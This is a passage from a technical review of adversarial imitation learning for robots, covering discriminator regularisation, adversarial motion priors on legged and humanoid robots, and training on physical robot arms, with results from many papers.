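Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and on a simulated Jaco arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator saw images, but the policy received accurate positions, so the comparison did not depend on how well the policy learned to interpret images. Demonstrations came from trained policies.

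All versions came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without image distortion failed from the start. The new method learned faster than GAIL with distortion and finished near the expert's level. On stacking, GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method did far better but also fell short of the expert.

The two discriminators again differed on withheld demonstrations. As training continued, GAIL's became less likely to accept them as the expert's, while the new one classified all of them as successes. The new method also did better than GAIL when the irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations than in the agent's practice, which gave the discriminator an obvious way to tell the two apart.

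Its main weakness is that nobody knows η in advance. η should rise as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the discriminator classify almost everything as a failure, and higher values made it classify almost everything as a success. Orsini and colleagues also tested this loss and found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. The loss was the best regulariser on their two tasks with human demonstrations, but on other tasks it was sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate.

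### Penalising cues that change between settings

A method that needs neither η nor specially chosen frames looks for cues whose meaning changes. If one nurse recorded demonstrations in the morning and another in the evening, brightness might identify the expert in one set and not in the other, while good steering would identify the expert in both. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, add a penalty that favours the second kind of cue. For data from setting e, the discriminator's loss becomes

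L_e(D) + λ × [ dL_e / dw at w = 1 ]²,

where L_e is the usual classification loss and w multiplies the logit. The penalty is zero when making the logit larger or smaller would not reduce the loss. A cue that is reliable in one setting and unreliable in another calls for large logits in the first and small ones in the second, so no single scale suits both.

The different settings can come from several demonstrators or from practice data gathered in different rounds of training. Ovinnikov and Buhmann state that the method doesn't need the settings to be labelled. Without labels, the penalty on a pooled batch checks only the overall scale of the logits, so it may work partly as ordinary regularisation against overconfidence.

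The penalty helped in some of the experiments. With an off-policy algorithm and ten demonstrations, it raised GAIL's score on Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, while a gradient penalty reached 3,292. But on HalfCheetah with PPO, it raised the score only from 2,577 to 2,788, while the gradient penalty reached 4,118. In a two-dimensional navigation task with two discriminator updates per round, the best version with the penalty did worse (−27,169) than GAIL without it (−22,320).

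These experiments show that the penalty can improve scores, but they provide little evidence that it does so by removing irrelevant cues, because none of them used images or included a known irrelevant cue that the researchers could remove. Ovinnikov and Buhmann call their results preliminary.

### Telling apart three causes of failure

A robot may fail its task after adversarial training because the policy exploits a wrong reward, the reward carries no usable signal, or the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise a sound reward. The table lists observations that distinguish these causes. The rewards should all come from one frozen discriminator, because the reward scale changes between training rounds.

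| Problem | Pattern in the learned reward | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits a wrong reward | The learner's total matches or exceeds the expert's, but it fails the task | Watch its highest-scoring episodes and compare their length with the expert's |
| The reward carries no usable signal | The learner's good and bad attempts score almost the same | Score new demonstrations, which may look no better than the learner's attempts |
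| The optimiser fails on a sound reward | Good attempts score clearly higher than bad ones, but the learner's total stays low | Train the same algorithm on the true reward, where it should fail as well |

In a related setting, Xu and Denil trained a reward model on states with known rewards and then kept it fixed, and the learners exploited it. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and in the stacking task it blocked the camera's view of the objects. The model predicted high rewards in all three cases. GAIL is less exposed to this error because the discriminator trains on the learner's latest behaviour and can lower the reward for it. However, retraining cannot remove the bias caused by episode endings, because the formula fixes the sign of the reward whatever value D takes.

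Żołna and colleagues deliberately created a reward with no usable signal by giving every demonstration frame a 1 and every learner frame a 0, as a discriminator would if it could separate them perfectly using an irrelevant cue. With the two extra blocks, the learner scored below 5 out of 200. On plain lifting it still reached about half of TRAIL's score, probably because the algorithm also trained on the demonstrations and could learn which states the expert valued. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence that the reward is informative.

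A discriminator close to 0.5 is also ambiguous. This happens when the learner matches the expert, which is the goal, but also when the discriminator has failed to find a useful difference between them. Only testing the policy on the task can distinguish the two cases. In *KlaskTron-IL*, training was numerically stable and the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, yet the resulting policy played badly.

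Żołna and colleagues also ran their reinforcement learning algorithm with the true reward instead of the discriminator's, still using the demonstrations. It solved only lifting, although TRAIL solved all four tasks with the same underlying algorithm. The true reward was correct, but it was zero until the task was complete, so the algorithm rarely received information about which actions helped. Failure with such a sparse reward does not prove that the algorithm would also fail with a more informative one. The check in the table therefore works better with a true reward that gives partial credit.

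The causes are harder to separate when the policy also learns from images. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier methods often reached less than 20% of the expert's performance on its tasks. The paper attributes this to a reward that keeps changing, the large amount of practice needed and the difficulty of extracting useful features from images. Its method trains the policy inside a learned model of the environment and matched the expert on most of the tasks. But it changes both the discriminator's input and the policy's training, so its success does not show which of these caused the earlier methods' poor results.

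Small diagnostic tasks avoid some of this confusion. Besides their tests for episode endings, Freire and colleagues use a grid world to test whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant inputs, giving the learner 20 random numbers alongside its two coordinates. They test exploration with a maze that requires ten correct choices in a row. One of the three GAIL implementations scored significantly lower than the other two in the grid world.

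## Legged robots trained in simulation and run on hardware

Transferring a policy from simulation to a physical legged robot is difficult because a bad action can make the robot fall. Much of the adversarial imitation work on legged robots uses adversarial motion priors (AMP), a variant of GAIL that Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed for animated characters.

### A style reward beside a task reward

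GAIL's whole reward comes from the discriminator. AMP adds a hand-written reward for the task:

r = w_task × r_task + w_style × r_style.

The task reward covers what the character should achieve, such as walking in a given direction at 2 m/s. The style reward comes from the discriminator and covers how the character moves. Peng and colleagues gave the two equal weight.

The demonstrations are usually motion capture, which contains no motor commands, so the discriminator classifies transitions between consecutive states, as in Torabi and colleagues' adaptation of GAIL. Its inputs are the body's velocity, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. These inputs include no information about the task, so one set of clips can be used for many tasks.

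AMP's discriminator doesn't estimate a probability. It learns to give a score d of 1 to recorded transitions and −1 to the learner's, by minimising the squared error. The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (d − 1)²).

A discriminator score of 1 earns a reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 or below earns nothing. Peng and colleagues chose a squared-error loss because the usual classification loss becomes flat once the discriminator is confident. They also penalised steep changes in the score around the recorded transitions. When they removed components one at a time, performance fell most without this gradient penalty.

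For a fixed policy, and ignoring the gradient penalty, the optimal score for a transition is (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the transition's frequency in the recordings and ρ_π is its frequency in the learner's practice. If the two frequencies match for every transition, the score is 0 and the style reward is 0.75 everywhere, so only the task reward distinguishes one action from another.

The choice of clips limits how well the character can do the task. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to move at commanded speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With clips of walking, jogging and running, it changed gait as the target speed rose and scored a task reward of 0.90 out of a possible 1. With walking clips alone, it never ran and scored 0.46.

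The main alternative to AMP is motion tracking, which rewards the character for matching a particular recorded pose at each moment. Peng and colleagues compared the two without a task reward, giving each character a single clip to imitate. Tracking produced smaller pose errors on 18 of the 20 clips. Unlike AMP, however, it requires someone to design the error measure and, with many clips, a rule for choosing which one to follow.

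Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator alongside each policy. *ASE* (2022), a later paper on animated characters, notes that policies trained against a frozen discriminator often exploit its quirks. In its experiments, reusing the discriminator worked much better when a pretrained controller limited the character to natural movements.

### What a walking robot is evidence for

Ho and Ermon claimed that a learner could reproduce an expert's behaviour from demonstrations and practice, without being given a reward. But an AMP policy receives a task reward, and it often has to do things that its clips don't show. If the robot walks where its operator tells it to, the task reward may be the main reason.

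Robotics teams also vary the simulator's physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Each simulated robot might have a slightly different mass, motor strength and grip on the floor, and random pushes knock it off course. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot. Domain randomisation addresses the distribution shift caused by a change of environment, which GAIL's objective does not cover. The pushes also let the policy practise recovering from unfamiliar states, whatever reward it is learning from.

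A successful AMP robot is therefore evidence for a combination of methods. It also provides no direct comparison with behavioural cloning, because motion capture lacks the motor commands that a clone would copy. The most informative experiments change only the style reward or only the reference motions.

### A quadruped that learned from a dog

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) brought AMP to a physical robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used 4.5 seconds of motion data from a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, which they mapped onto the body of the A1, a four-legged robot. The task reward, for following speed and turning rate commands, had a weight of 0.35, and the style reward had a weight of 0.65.

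Training ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel for 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of robot time, and took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The simulator varied the floor's friction, added or removed up to 1 kg, changed the motor gains by up to 15% and pushed the robot at random.

Escontrela and colleagues compared AMP with a hand-designed style reward of 13 terms and with the task reward alone. The table gives results from simulation. Cost of transport is the mechanical power the motors supply divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so lower values mean more efficient movement.

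| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached, AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed reached, hand-designed style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-designed style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

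The policy trained on the task reward alone followed the commands most closely at three of the four speeds, but it did this by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too dangerous to run on the robot. The policy trained with AMP used 21–32% less energy than the one trained with the hand-designed reward and followed the commands about as accurately, though it moved a little too slowly and the other a little too fast.

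The style reward therefore helped with sim-to-real transfer by steering the policy away from movements that work only in a simulator and towards movements that a real animal had made. This has little to do with compounding error. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved.

On the physical A1, the AMP policy followed varying speed commands and a route with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot changed from a pace, in which the legs on each side swing together, to a canter. The evidence is mostly qualitative, with plots and image sequences rather than counts of successes and falls. All the policies trained with randomised physics, so the comparison does not show how much the style reward contributed to the successful transfer.

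### A backflip from a hand-carried robot

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2022) came closer to GAIL's original claim by removing the task reward. The robot was the Solo 8, a small quadruped with eight motorised joints. A person carried it through each motion 20 times with its motors off. The recordings contained only the movement, tilt and height of its body, so the policy had to learn the leg movements without demonstrations of them.

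A person can carry a robot along a path that it could never follow under its own power. The discriminator then easily distinguishes this demonstration from the learner's attempts and soon saturates. AMP's squared error does not prevent this. The discriminator can still score all the learner's attempts at −1 or below, where the style reward is zero, so a jump that gets halfway to a backflip earns no more than one that barely leaves the ground.

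Li and colleagues replaced the squared error with a Wasserstein objective. Their method, WASABI, trains the discriminator to minimise

E_π[d] − E_E[d],

the learner's average score minus the average score of the demonstrations. No target value tells the scores where to stop, so the method has to limit how steeply they can change. As with the gradient penalty in GAIL, every step towards the demonstration then raises the score. The discriminator can be as good as the limit allows and still give the policy a direction in which to improve.

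If the score can change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the largest possible difference in average score between the two sets of transitions equals the Wasserstein distance between them. WASABI enforces this limit only loosely, by keeping the network's weights small and penalising scores that change steeply at the demonstrations, so its score difference only roughly estimates that distance. It also rescales the rewards to an average of zero. Early attempts at a hard motion then tend to earn negative rewards, which could encourage the robot to end the episode by falling. To prevent this, Li and colleagues subtract 5/(1 − γ) from the reward, or 500 when γ is 0.99, whenever the body hits the ground.

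The table gives the distance between the robot's motion and the demonstrations after aligning their timing, so lower is better. The figures can be compared within a column but not between motions. The least-squares method uses AMP's discriminator without a task reward.

| Method | Leap | Wave | Stand on hind legs | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASABI, simulation | 132 | 247 | 351 | 477 |
| Least squares, simulation | 155 | 231 | 678 | 814 |
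| Standing still | 216 | 460 | 494 | 878 |
| WASABI, physical robot | – | 215 | – | 504 |

The two objectives did about equally well on the leap and the wave (a rippling gait). Least squares failed on the two harder motions, and on the stand its result was further from the demonstrations than a robot that did not move. This fits the explanation about saturation, since a discriminator can most easily tell the harder motions apart from early attempts. However, the test put AMP at a disadvantage. AMP normally starts practice episodes from recorded poses, which was impossible here because the recordings contained no joint angles.

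Li and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations from simulated experts and scored them with hand-written task rewards. WASABI's best backflip score was 0.36, against 0.77 for the expert, although they describe its performance as comparable to the experts'. Policies trained with the least-squares loss scored at most 0.12.

The leap, wave and backflip worked on the physical robot. When trained to stand on its hind legs, the robot got up and then lost its balance. The same happened with a policy trained on the hand-written reward, which suggests the learned reward did not cause the failure. Li and colleagues point out that the Solo 8 has no joints for moving its legs sideways, and suspect that the simulator also modelled the contact between feet and floor inaccurately.

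These hardware results depended on external cameras that tracked markers on the robot to measure its position and speed. For the leap and the wave, the reward also included a hand-written bonus for keeping the feet off the ground. The backflip needed no such bonus, so it is stronger evidence that an adversarial reward can teach a difficult motion by itself.

### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

In more recent systems, the discriminator is a smaller part of training. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid that can follow a recorded motion, reach a pose or maximise a new reward without retraining. The policy receives a list of numbers, z, that specifies the behaviour. One part of the training objective teaches the policy to carry out that behaviour, and another penalises unsafe movements such as pushing a joint to its limit. The discriminator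 supplies the remaining part, a reward of D/(1 − D) for moving like the people in a dataset of 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long.

The discriminator also takes z as input, so it tests whether a movement is human-like for that particular behaviour. Training took place in simulation with randomised masses, friction and sensor errors, which made the task harder. In simulation, the policy for the real robot did worse than an idealised version with perfect information and fixed physics: 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards.

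Running the same policy, the physical G1 walked, danced, withstood kicks and shoves, and stood up after someone pulled it to the ground. The researchers credit its natural recoveries mostly to the training algorithm, the discriminator's reward and the safety penalties. Their hardware tests were qualitative and did not include a policy trained without the discriminator, so the tests cannot confirm the discriminator's contribution.

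In one test of a changed environment, the robot had to stand on one leg with a 4 kg weight on its torso. With the original prompt, it became unstable and hit something within 5 seconds. The team then searched for a better prompt without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The human-like training data had not prepared the policy for the extra load, but the policy already contained a behaviour that could handle it.

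*DAMP* (2026) reports a more systematic hardware evaluation, with 20 trials for each terrain type and difficulty, including stairs, ramps and rough ground. Its humanoid also completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025. The paper credits both the motion prior and a method for estimating the robot's state from its sensor readings.

A strong style reward can also restrict a robot's movement. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a reward would probably turn running into a smooth fast walk, because a run needs large movements and time in the air. The paper predicts this effect but does not measure it. The prediction agrees with the effect that walking clips had on Peng and colleagues' simulated humanoid.

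### Motions that no robot could perform

A humanoid robot has different proportions and weaker joints than a person, so engineers must map human motion capture onto its body before training, a step called retargeting. Simple methods match the poses and ignore the forces. In the resulting motion, the feet can slide along the floor or sink into it, and some movements can require more torque than the motors can provide.

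A simulated robot is bound by the simulator's physics, so it cannot reproduce these errors. The discriminator can use them to recognise the reference motion however well the robot moves, much as it used irrelevant blocks in Żołna and colleagues' camera images. The policy then gets low rewards that it cannot improve.

One response is to calculate reference motions that obey the laws of physics. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this, and trains the discriminator on momentum and contact forces instead of poses. The strongest push its humanoid could withstand 80% of the time was 16.7% stronger than with AMP, and its average recovery time was 47.9% shorter.

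Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching, introduced in *PDM*, trains two policies at the same time and has a second simulated robot perform the motion.

1. A tracking policy follows the retargeted motion as closely as the simulated physics allows, with a conventional reward for matching each pose.
2. A task policy pursues a task reward and never sees the reference motion.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output gives the task policy a style reward.

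Both policies control the same kind of simulated robot, so neither can slide its feet in ways the physics forbids. The discriminator's logit, z, estimates log(ρ_track/ρ_task), where ρ_track and ρ_task measure how often each policy visits a state. Rewarding the task policy with z reduces the KL divergence between its behaviour and the tracking policy's, as in AIRL. Because negative rewards can encourage short episodes, the method converts the logit to

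0.25 × (max(z, −2) + 2),

which is 0.5 when the two policies match and never falls below zero.

In principle, a reward based on −z can also draw the tracking policy towards the task policy, making the influence two-way, but the researchers switched this reward off for the main comparison with AMP and the hardware tests. When they tried it on a running motion, increasing its weight made tracking less accurate without bringing the policies measurably closer. With no tracking reward, both policies failed. The results therefore support training on a tracking policy's behaviour, but not the two-way matching.

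With AMP, Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid designing a pose-by-pose tracking reward, but Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching uses one to train its tracking policy. Each round of training can also take up to twice as long because the method updates two policies.

### Twelve clips and a test of action noise

The researchers compared three methods on 12 motion clips across three simulated bodies, without a task reward. AMP used the retargeted clips as its reference. A variant, AMP-Rollout, first trained a tracking policy, then recorded its motion without random variation and used that fixed recording as the reference. The new method used fresh, slightly random behaviour from a tracking policy that was still learning.

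The comparison measured the error in the robot's position and pose. It also measured the logit gap, which is the discriminator's average logit on reference behaviour minus its average logit on the learner's behaviour. A large gap is a sign of saturation.

| Result | AMP-Rollout | Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tracking error than AMP | 6 of 12 clips | 7 of 12 clips |
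| Smaller logit gap than AMP | 10 of 12 clips | 12 of 12 clips |

The new method also had a smaller logit gap than AMP-Rollout on every clip. The tracking results are much less decisive, because if the new method and AMP were equally good, the new method would still win at least 7 of 12 clips about 39% of the time. The gains were concentrated in cartwheels and kicks, where retargeting errors are likely to be worst, and AMP-Rollout was the most accurate method on those clips. Physically possible references gave little benefit on running and walking.

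*PDM* calls the logit gap only a "relaxed comparison", because each method trains its own discriminator on different data. The gap can also shrink without the learner getting any closer to the human motion, because random variation in the reference makes the reference harder for the discriminator to recognise.

In an experiment on one running clip, the researchers tested the effect of this variation by freezing a fully trained tracking policy and adding different amounts of random noise to its actions. The task policy's own noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 throughout.

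With no noise in the tracking policy, the two sets of logits first approached each other and then separated quickly, as they did under AMP, and the discriminator relied heavily on a few features. As the noise rose to 0.05, the logits moved closer to zero and the discriminator used its inputs more evenly. At a noise level of 0.1, the tracking policy could no longer perform the motion, and the logits moved apart again.

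In the noise-free case, a simulated robot had performed the reference motion, so retargeting errors could not explain why the discriminator recognised it. The discriminator more likely relied on the narrow, repetitive path of a policy that never varies its actions. Using physically possible reference motions may therefore not be enough to prevent saturation.

However, the task policy's tracking error was lowest at a noise level of 0.03, while the discriminator performed worst at 0.05. Weakening the discriminator is not a sufficient goal, because too much noise also blurs the motion the policy is supposed to learn.

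### Tests on the PM01 humanoid

The hardware tests used the PM01, a humanoid about 1.5 metres tall that weighs about 42 kg. Only the task policy ran on the robot. It used measurements of the robot's own joints and body, with no camera or terrain map. Training took about 20 hours per skill on one graphics processor.

The robot walked, crawled, jumped with both feet, climbed stairs, got up from the floor and performed a forward flip on command. It also climbed onto boxes 0.40 and 0.56 metres high without sensing their height. When a leg missed the top of the box, the robot tried the step again. After a mild push it kept its balance by stepping, and after a hard push it fell and got up through a kneeling position.

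Some of this generalisation came from the simulator. The reference motion showed only a 0.40-metre box, but the policy practised on boxes from 0.4 to 0.8 metres high, so the higher box was not new to it. Training also included random pushes every one to three seconds. The style reward kept the movements close to the reference while the policy learned to handle these variations. The results are demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how reliable the robot is.

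AMP did much worse on several of these tasks, but its failures occurred in simulation. In the get-up task, the simulated robot got stuck with its body bent, propped up on its head. The researchers suggest retargeting errors or exploitation of the task reward as possible causes, but tested neither. Exploitation is plausible because the task reward depended on an upright trunk and a stable stance, without specifying how to reach them. AMP also failed to climb the box, and it failed to complete the flip even with much longer training.

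It did learn to walk and climb stairs when the task reward included extra terms for details such as foot clearance. In simulated walking with the same task reward, the new method's cost of transport was lower than AMP's by 51% at 0.5 m/s, 26% at 1 m/s and 10% at 1.5 m/s, measured over five seconds at each speed.

Part of the difference on the harder tasks may be due to how AMP was implemented. The researchers' own AMP baseline had learned some of the robot tasks poorly, so for the 12-clip comparison they switched to a software package with a well-tuned version. The failures at getting up, climbing and flipping came from the original set-up. Orsini and colleagues found that most random combinations of settings failed on a simulated humanoid, although the best ones matched the expert, so failures by one version of AMP do not prove that the method cannot learn these tasks.

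### When a policy copies only part of the motion

Even when the discriminator's reward is informative, the policy can end up repeating a small part of its motion data, which is called mode collapse. Peng and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid a clip of a front flip, and it learned to shuffle forwards without leaving the ground. Every early attempt at a flip probably ended in a fall, which shuffling avoided.

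The same thing sometimes happened to the forward flip in *PDM*, where the policy moved forwards but left out key parts of the motion. Task rewards and rules for ending failed attempts helped. For the flip, the task reward scored the robot on rotating its trunk on schedule and landing on its feet, so shuffling no longer earned a high reward. The policy then learned a flip that worked on the physical PM01. AMP failed with the same task reward, so the task reward also needs a useful style reward alongside it.

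Mode collapse is a particular risk when the policy is trained on many different motion clips. If half the recorded transitions are walking and half are running, but the policy only walks, AMP's optimal discriminator output for walking is (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33, which still gives a style reward of 0.56. Good running would earn nearly 1, but the policy never runs well enough to receive that reward.

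Labelling the clips removes this easy option. If both the robot and the discriminator receive the label "run", only running counts as recorded behaviour, so walking scores −1 and gets no reward. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) uses this approach for walking, running and jumping, and BFM-Zero's discriminator works similarly with z in place of a label. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) instead changes the motion prior during training according to the robot's state and command, so a fallen robot learns from different clips than a running one.

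*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that when motions are labeled by class, mode collapse can occur only within a class. A robot told to run will run, but it may learn only one of the running styles in its data.

To counter collapse within a single motion, WASABI can give its discriminator several consecutive states instead of two, which makes it harder for the policy to score well with only a few safe transitions. In simulated tests with expert demonstrations of the hind-leg stand, longer sequences led to faster learning and slightly better results. With the hand-carried demonstrations, longer sequences had no clear benefit and sometimes prevented the robot from learning a motion it could learn with shorter ones.

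## Robot arms and a tabletop game robot

The legged robots trained entirely in simulation, so the hardware tests could only check finished policies. Several teams have trained policies directly on physical robot arms, which required methods that learn from far fewer attempts. Another team tested GAIL in a simulator whose motor model came from measurements of a real game-playing robot.

### What practice costs on a physical machine

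Training on a real robot arm is slow. In *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022), an arm completed about 6,000 steps in an hour of training. An arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) took about 90 minutes to complete 6,200. At the faster rate, the 25 million steps that Ho and Ermon used for most of their walking and running tasks would take almost six months of non-stop practice.

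Each attempt also requires resetting the scene. A simulator can put a mug back in its place instantly, but on a real table a person or another program has to do it. Some tasks make this easier. In many of Haldar and colleagues' tasks, the arm already holds the object, such as a hanger or a cup, and the goal never moves, so moving the arm to a new starting position resets most of the scene.

GAIL finds better actions by trying random variations. On a real robot arm, some of those variations drive the gripper into the table. Engineers can limit the arm's speed and reach, but limits that prevent damage may also rule out movements the task needs.

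Wear is harder to quantify. Gears loosen and gripper pads become smooth, so the arm at the end of a long training run differs slightly from the arm at the start. The older data in a replay buffer therefore comes from both earlier policies and, in effect, a slightly different arm.

A policy trained without control delays will keep overshooting on a robot that has them. If a gripper moves at 20 cm per second and each command takes effect a tenth of a second late, the gripper travels another 2 cm before it responds. If the demonstrator's equipment and the learner's have different delays, the discriminator could also distinguish expert from learner by the time between command and movement, which the learner cannot change by performing the task better.

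### A mixed reward, trained in simulation

In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) avoided most of these difficulties by training entirely in simulation and using a physical robot only for testing. Their policy controlled a Kinova Jaco arm using camera images and joint readings. For each of six simulated tasks, a person used a handheld motion controller to record 30 demonstrations in less than half an hour.

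The reward combined imitation with success at the task:

r = λ r_GAIL + (1 − λ) r_task,

where r_GAIL is the original −log(1 − D), capped at 10, and λ is 0.5. The task reward rose in stages. For stacking one block on another, it was 0.125 once the gripper reached the block, 0.25 once it lifted the block and 1 once it completed the stack. Episodes had a fixed length, so the always-positive GAIL reward could not encourage the arm to prolong them. Some episodes began from states in the demonstrations, which let the policy practise the later stages early in training.

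The mixed reward, which combines the GAIL and task rewards, solved all six tasks in simulation with occasional failures. Neither reward solved all six alone. GAIL alone beat the task reward alone only at pouring, which mostly requires reproducing the demonstrator's movement. Zhu and colleagues suspect that, for the other five tasks, 30 demonstrations were too few to teach a policy how to handle contact with varied objects.

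The discriminator received only the objects' positions, absolute or relative to each other and to the gripper. When it also received the state of the arm, the policy learned to lift a block but not to stack it. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the arm's state had made the discriminator focus on irrelevant aspects of the behaviour, much as the extra blocks did in later experiments by Żołna and colleagues.

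Without further training, the lifting policy succeeded in 16 of 25 trials on the physical Jaco, and the stacking policy in 7 of 20. The stacking policy reached the block in every trial and lifted it in 16. Zhu and colleagues blame differences from the simulator: the real blocks were foam and bounced unpredictably, the camera images did not quite match the simulated ones, and the arm often carried out commands after a varying delay.

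To prepare the policy for the delays, they gave it extra training in which each new command had a 50% chance of taking effect. Otherwise, the simulated arm repeated the last command it had carried out. The lifting policy succeeded in 12 of 25 trials before this training and in four more after it, a gain that could easily be chance. Success rose or stayed the same at four of the five block positions, but fell from three in five to none at the other.

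These trials provide little evidence of how much GAIL contributed. In simulation, the task reward alone did about as well as the mixed reward at lifting, and no policy trained without the GAIL reward was tested on the physical arm. Stacking is a better test because it required the mixed reward in simulation, but the physical arm usually failed at it.

*Hindsight Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) also trained policies in simulation and tested them on hardware. It reports that the reaching and grasping policies worked on a physical UR5 arm without additional training.

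### Twenty-five rounds on a UR5

Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019) ran adversarial training on a physical arm in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*. They began with the version of GAIL that compares transitions instead of state-action pairs and replaced its policy and learning algorithm with much simpler ones.

1. Run the current controller five times and record the states and actions.
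2. Fit a linear model for each time step that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Update a discriminator that separates the expert's transitions from the learner's, using a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty.
4. Use the linear model to work out which transition each action would cause, and the discriminator to work out its cost. Approximate that cost with a quadratic function and calculate the best linear controller for it, without moving too far from the old one.

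The saving comes from the last step because, for linear motion and a quadratic cost, a standard formula (the linear-quadratic regulator) gives the best controller directly. The arm does not have to find good actions by chance.

The task was to move the gripper from a fixed starting pose to a point in space. The expert was another controller, trained on a hand-written cost function based on distance, and the learner's state included its distance from the target. In simulation, the new method learned much faster than the original and peaked after about 30 rounds. Its performance began to decline around round 60, and the original method would eventually have overtaken it. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the linear controller had reached the limit of what it could represent while the discriminator kept improving.

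The physical UR5 trained for 25 rounds, each with five practice attempts and one evaluation lasting ten seconds apiece, for a total of about 25 minutes of movement. By the end, its score had begun to exceed the simulated arm's, perhaps because noise in the real motors led to wider exploration. The score measures closeness to the target on a scale from a random policy to the expert, and the paper gives no success rate. The run ended well before the stage at which the simulated controller deteriorated. The experiment shows that adversarial training can be practical on hardware when the task is simple enough for a linear controller.

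*DEALIO* (2021) develops the same approach, adding an update for the part of the cost that the quadratic approximation misses.

### A reward that the arm can fool

Singh and colleagues also trained on hardware, with a Sawyer arm that learned from camera images. For each task, a person supplied 80 pictures of successful outcomes instead of demonstrations. A classifier learned to recognise success, and its output served as the reward.

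A policy can exploit a classifier that stays fixed during training, as the learners did with Xu and Denil's fixed reward model. To guard against this, another version keeps retraining the classifier adversarially, as in GAIL, with the success pictures as positive examples and the robot's own experience as negative ones. Its discriminator has the same form as AIRL's.

Singh and colleagues added questions to the user. At regular intervals, their program picks the recent image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success and asks whether it is one. It does not ask about images just because the classifier is unsure about them, since a policy trained to maximize reward will exploit false successes and not missed ones. The table gives success rates over ten trials on the physical arm.

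| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions to the user, where allowed | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with user's answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial classifier | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Adversarial classifier with user's answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

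The top and bottom methods differ on every task, so the broad conclusion is fairly safe even with ten trials each. The middle rows are less reliable because they appear to describe one training run per task, and both methods varied a good deal between runs in simulation. The adversarial classifier solved a similar pushing task in all five simulated runs but failed every trial on the physical arm, where it had only 6,200 steps of training.

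Singh and colleagues attribute the adversarial version's weakness to a shortage of positive examples, since earlier work had sometimes used thousands. The adversarial version also labels the robot's own successes as failures, the same fault that Xu and Denil identified in GAIL. The user's answers help with both problems, because each confirmed success is added to the positive examples. But the method then needs a person to be available during training, which GAIL was supposed to avoid.

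### Replacing the discriminator with a measured distance

Haldar and colleagues trained a physical xArm from camera images, with a single joystick demonstration per task and an hour of practice. Their method, regularised optimal transport (ROT), begins with a cloned policy and improves it using a reward that doesn't come from a discriminator. After each attempt, the program pairs the learner's frames with the demonstration's so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The reward for the learner's frame t is

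r(t) = −Σ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′), summed over the demonstration's frames t′,

where C is the difference between two frames and μ is the weight that the pairing gives them. Each frame has a total weight of 1/T in an attempt of T frames.

Suppose a demonstration has three frames, with the gripper 0, 10 and 20 cm along its path. An attempt reaches 0, 5 and 10 cm. When its frames are paired with the demonstration's, the differences are 0, 5 and 10 cm, so its rewards are 0, −1.7 and −3.3. A better attempt that reaches 0, 8 and 16 cm earns 0, −0.7 and −1.3. A saturated discriminator would give the two attempts almost the same reward.

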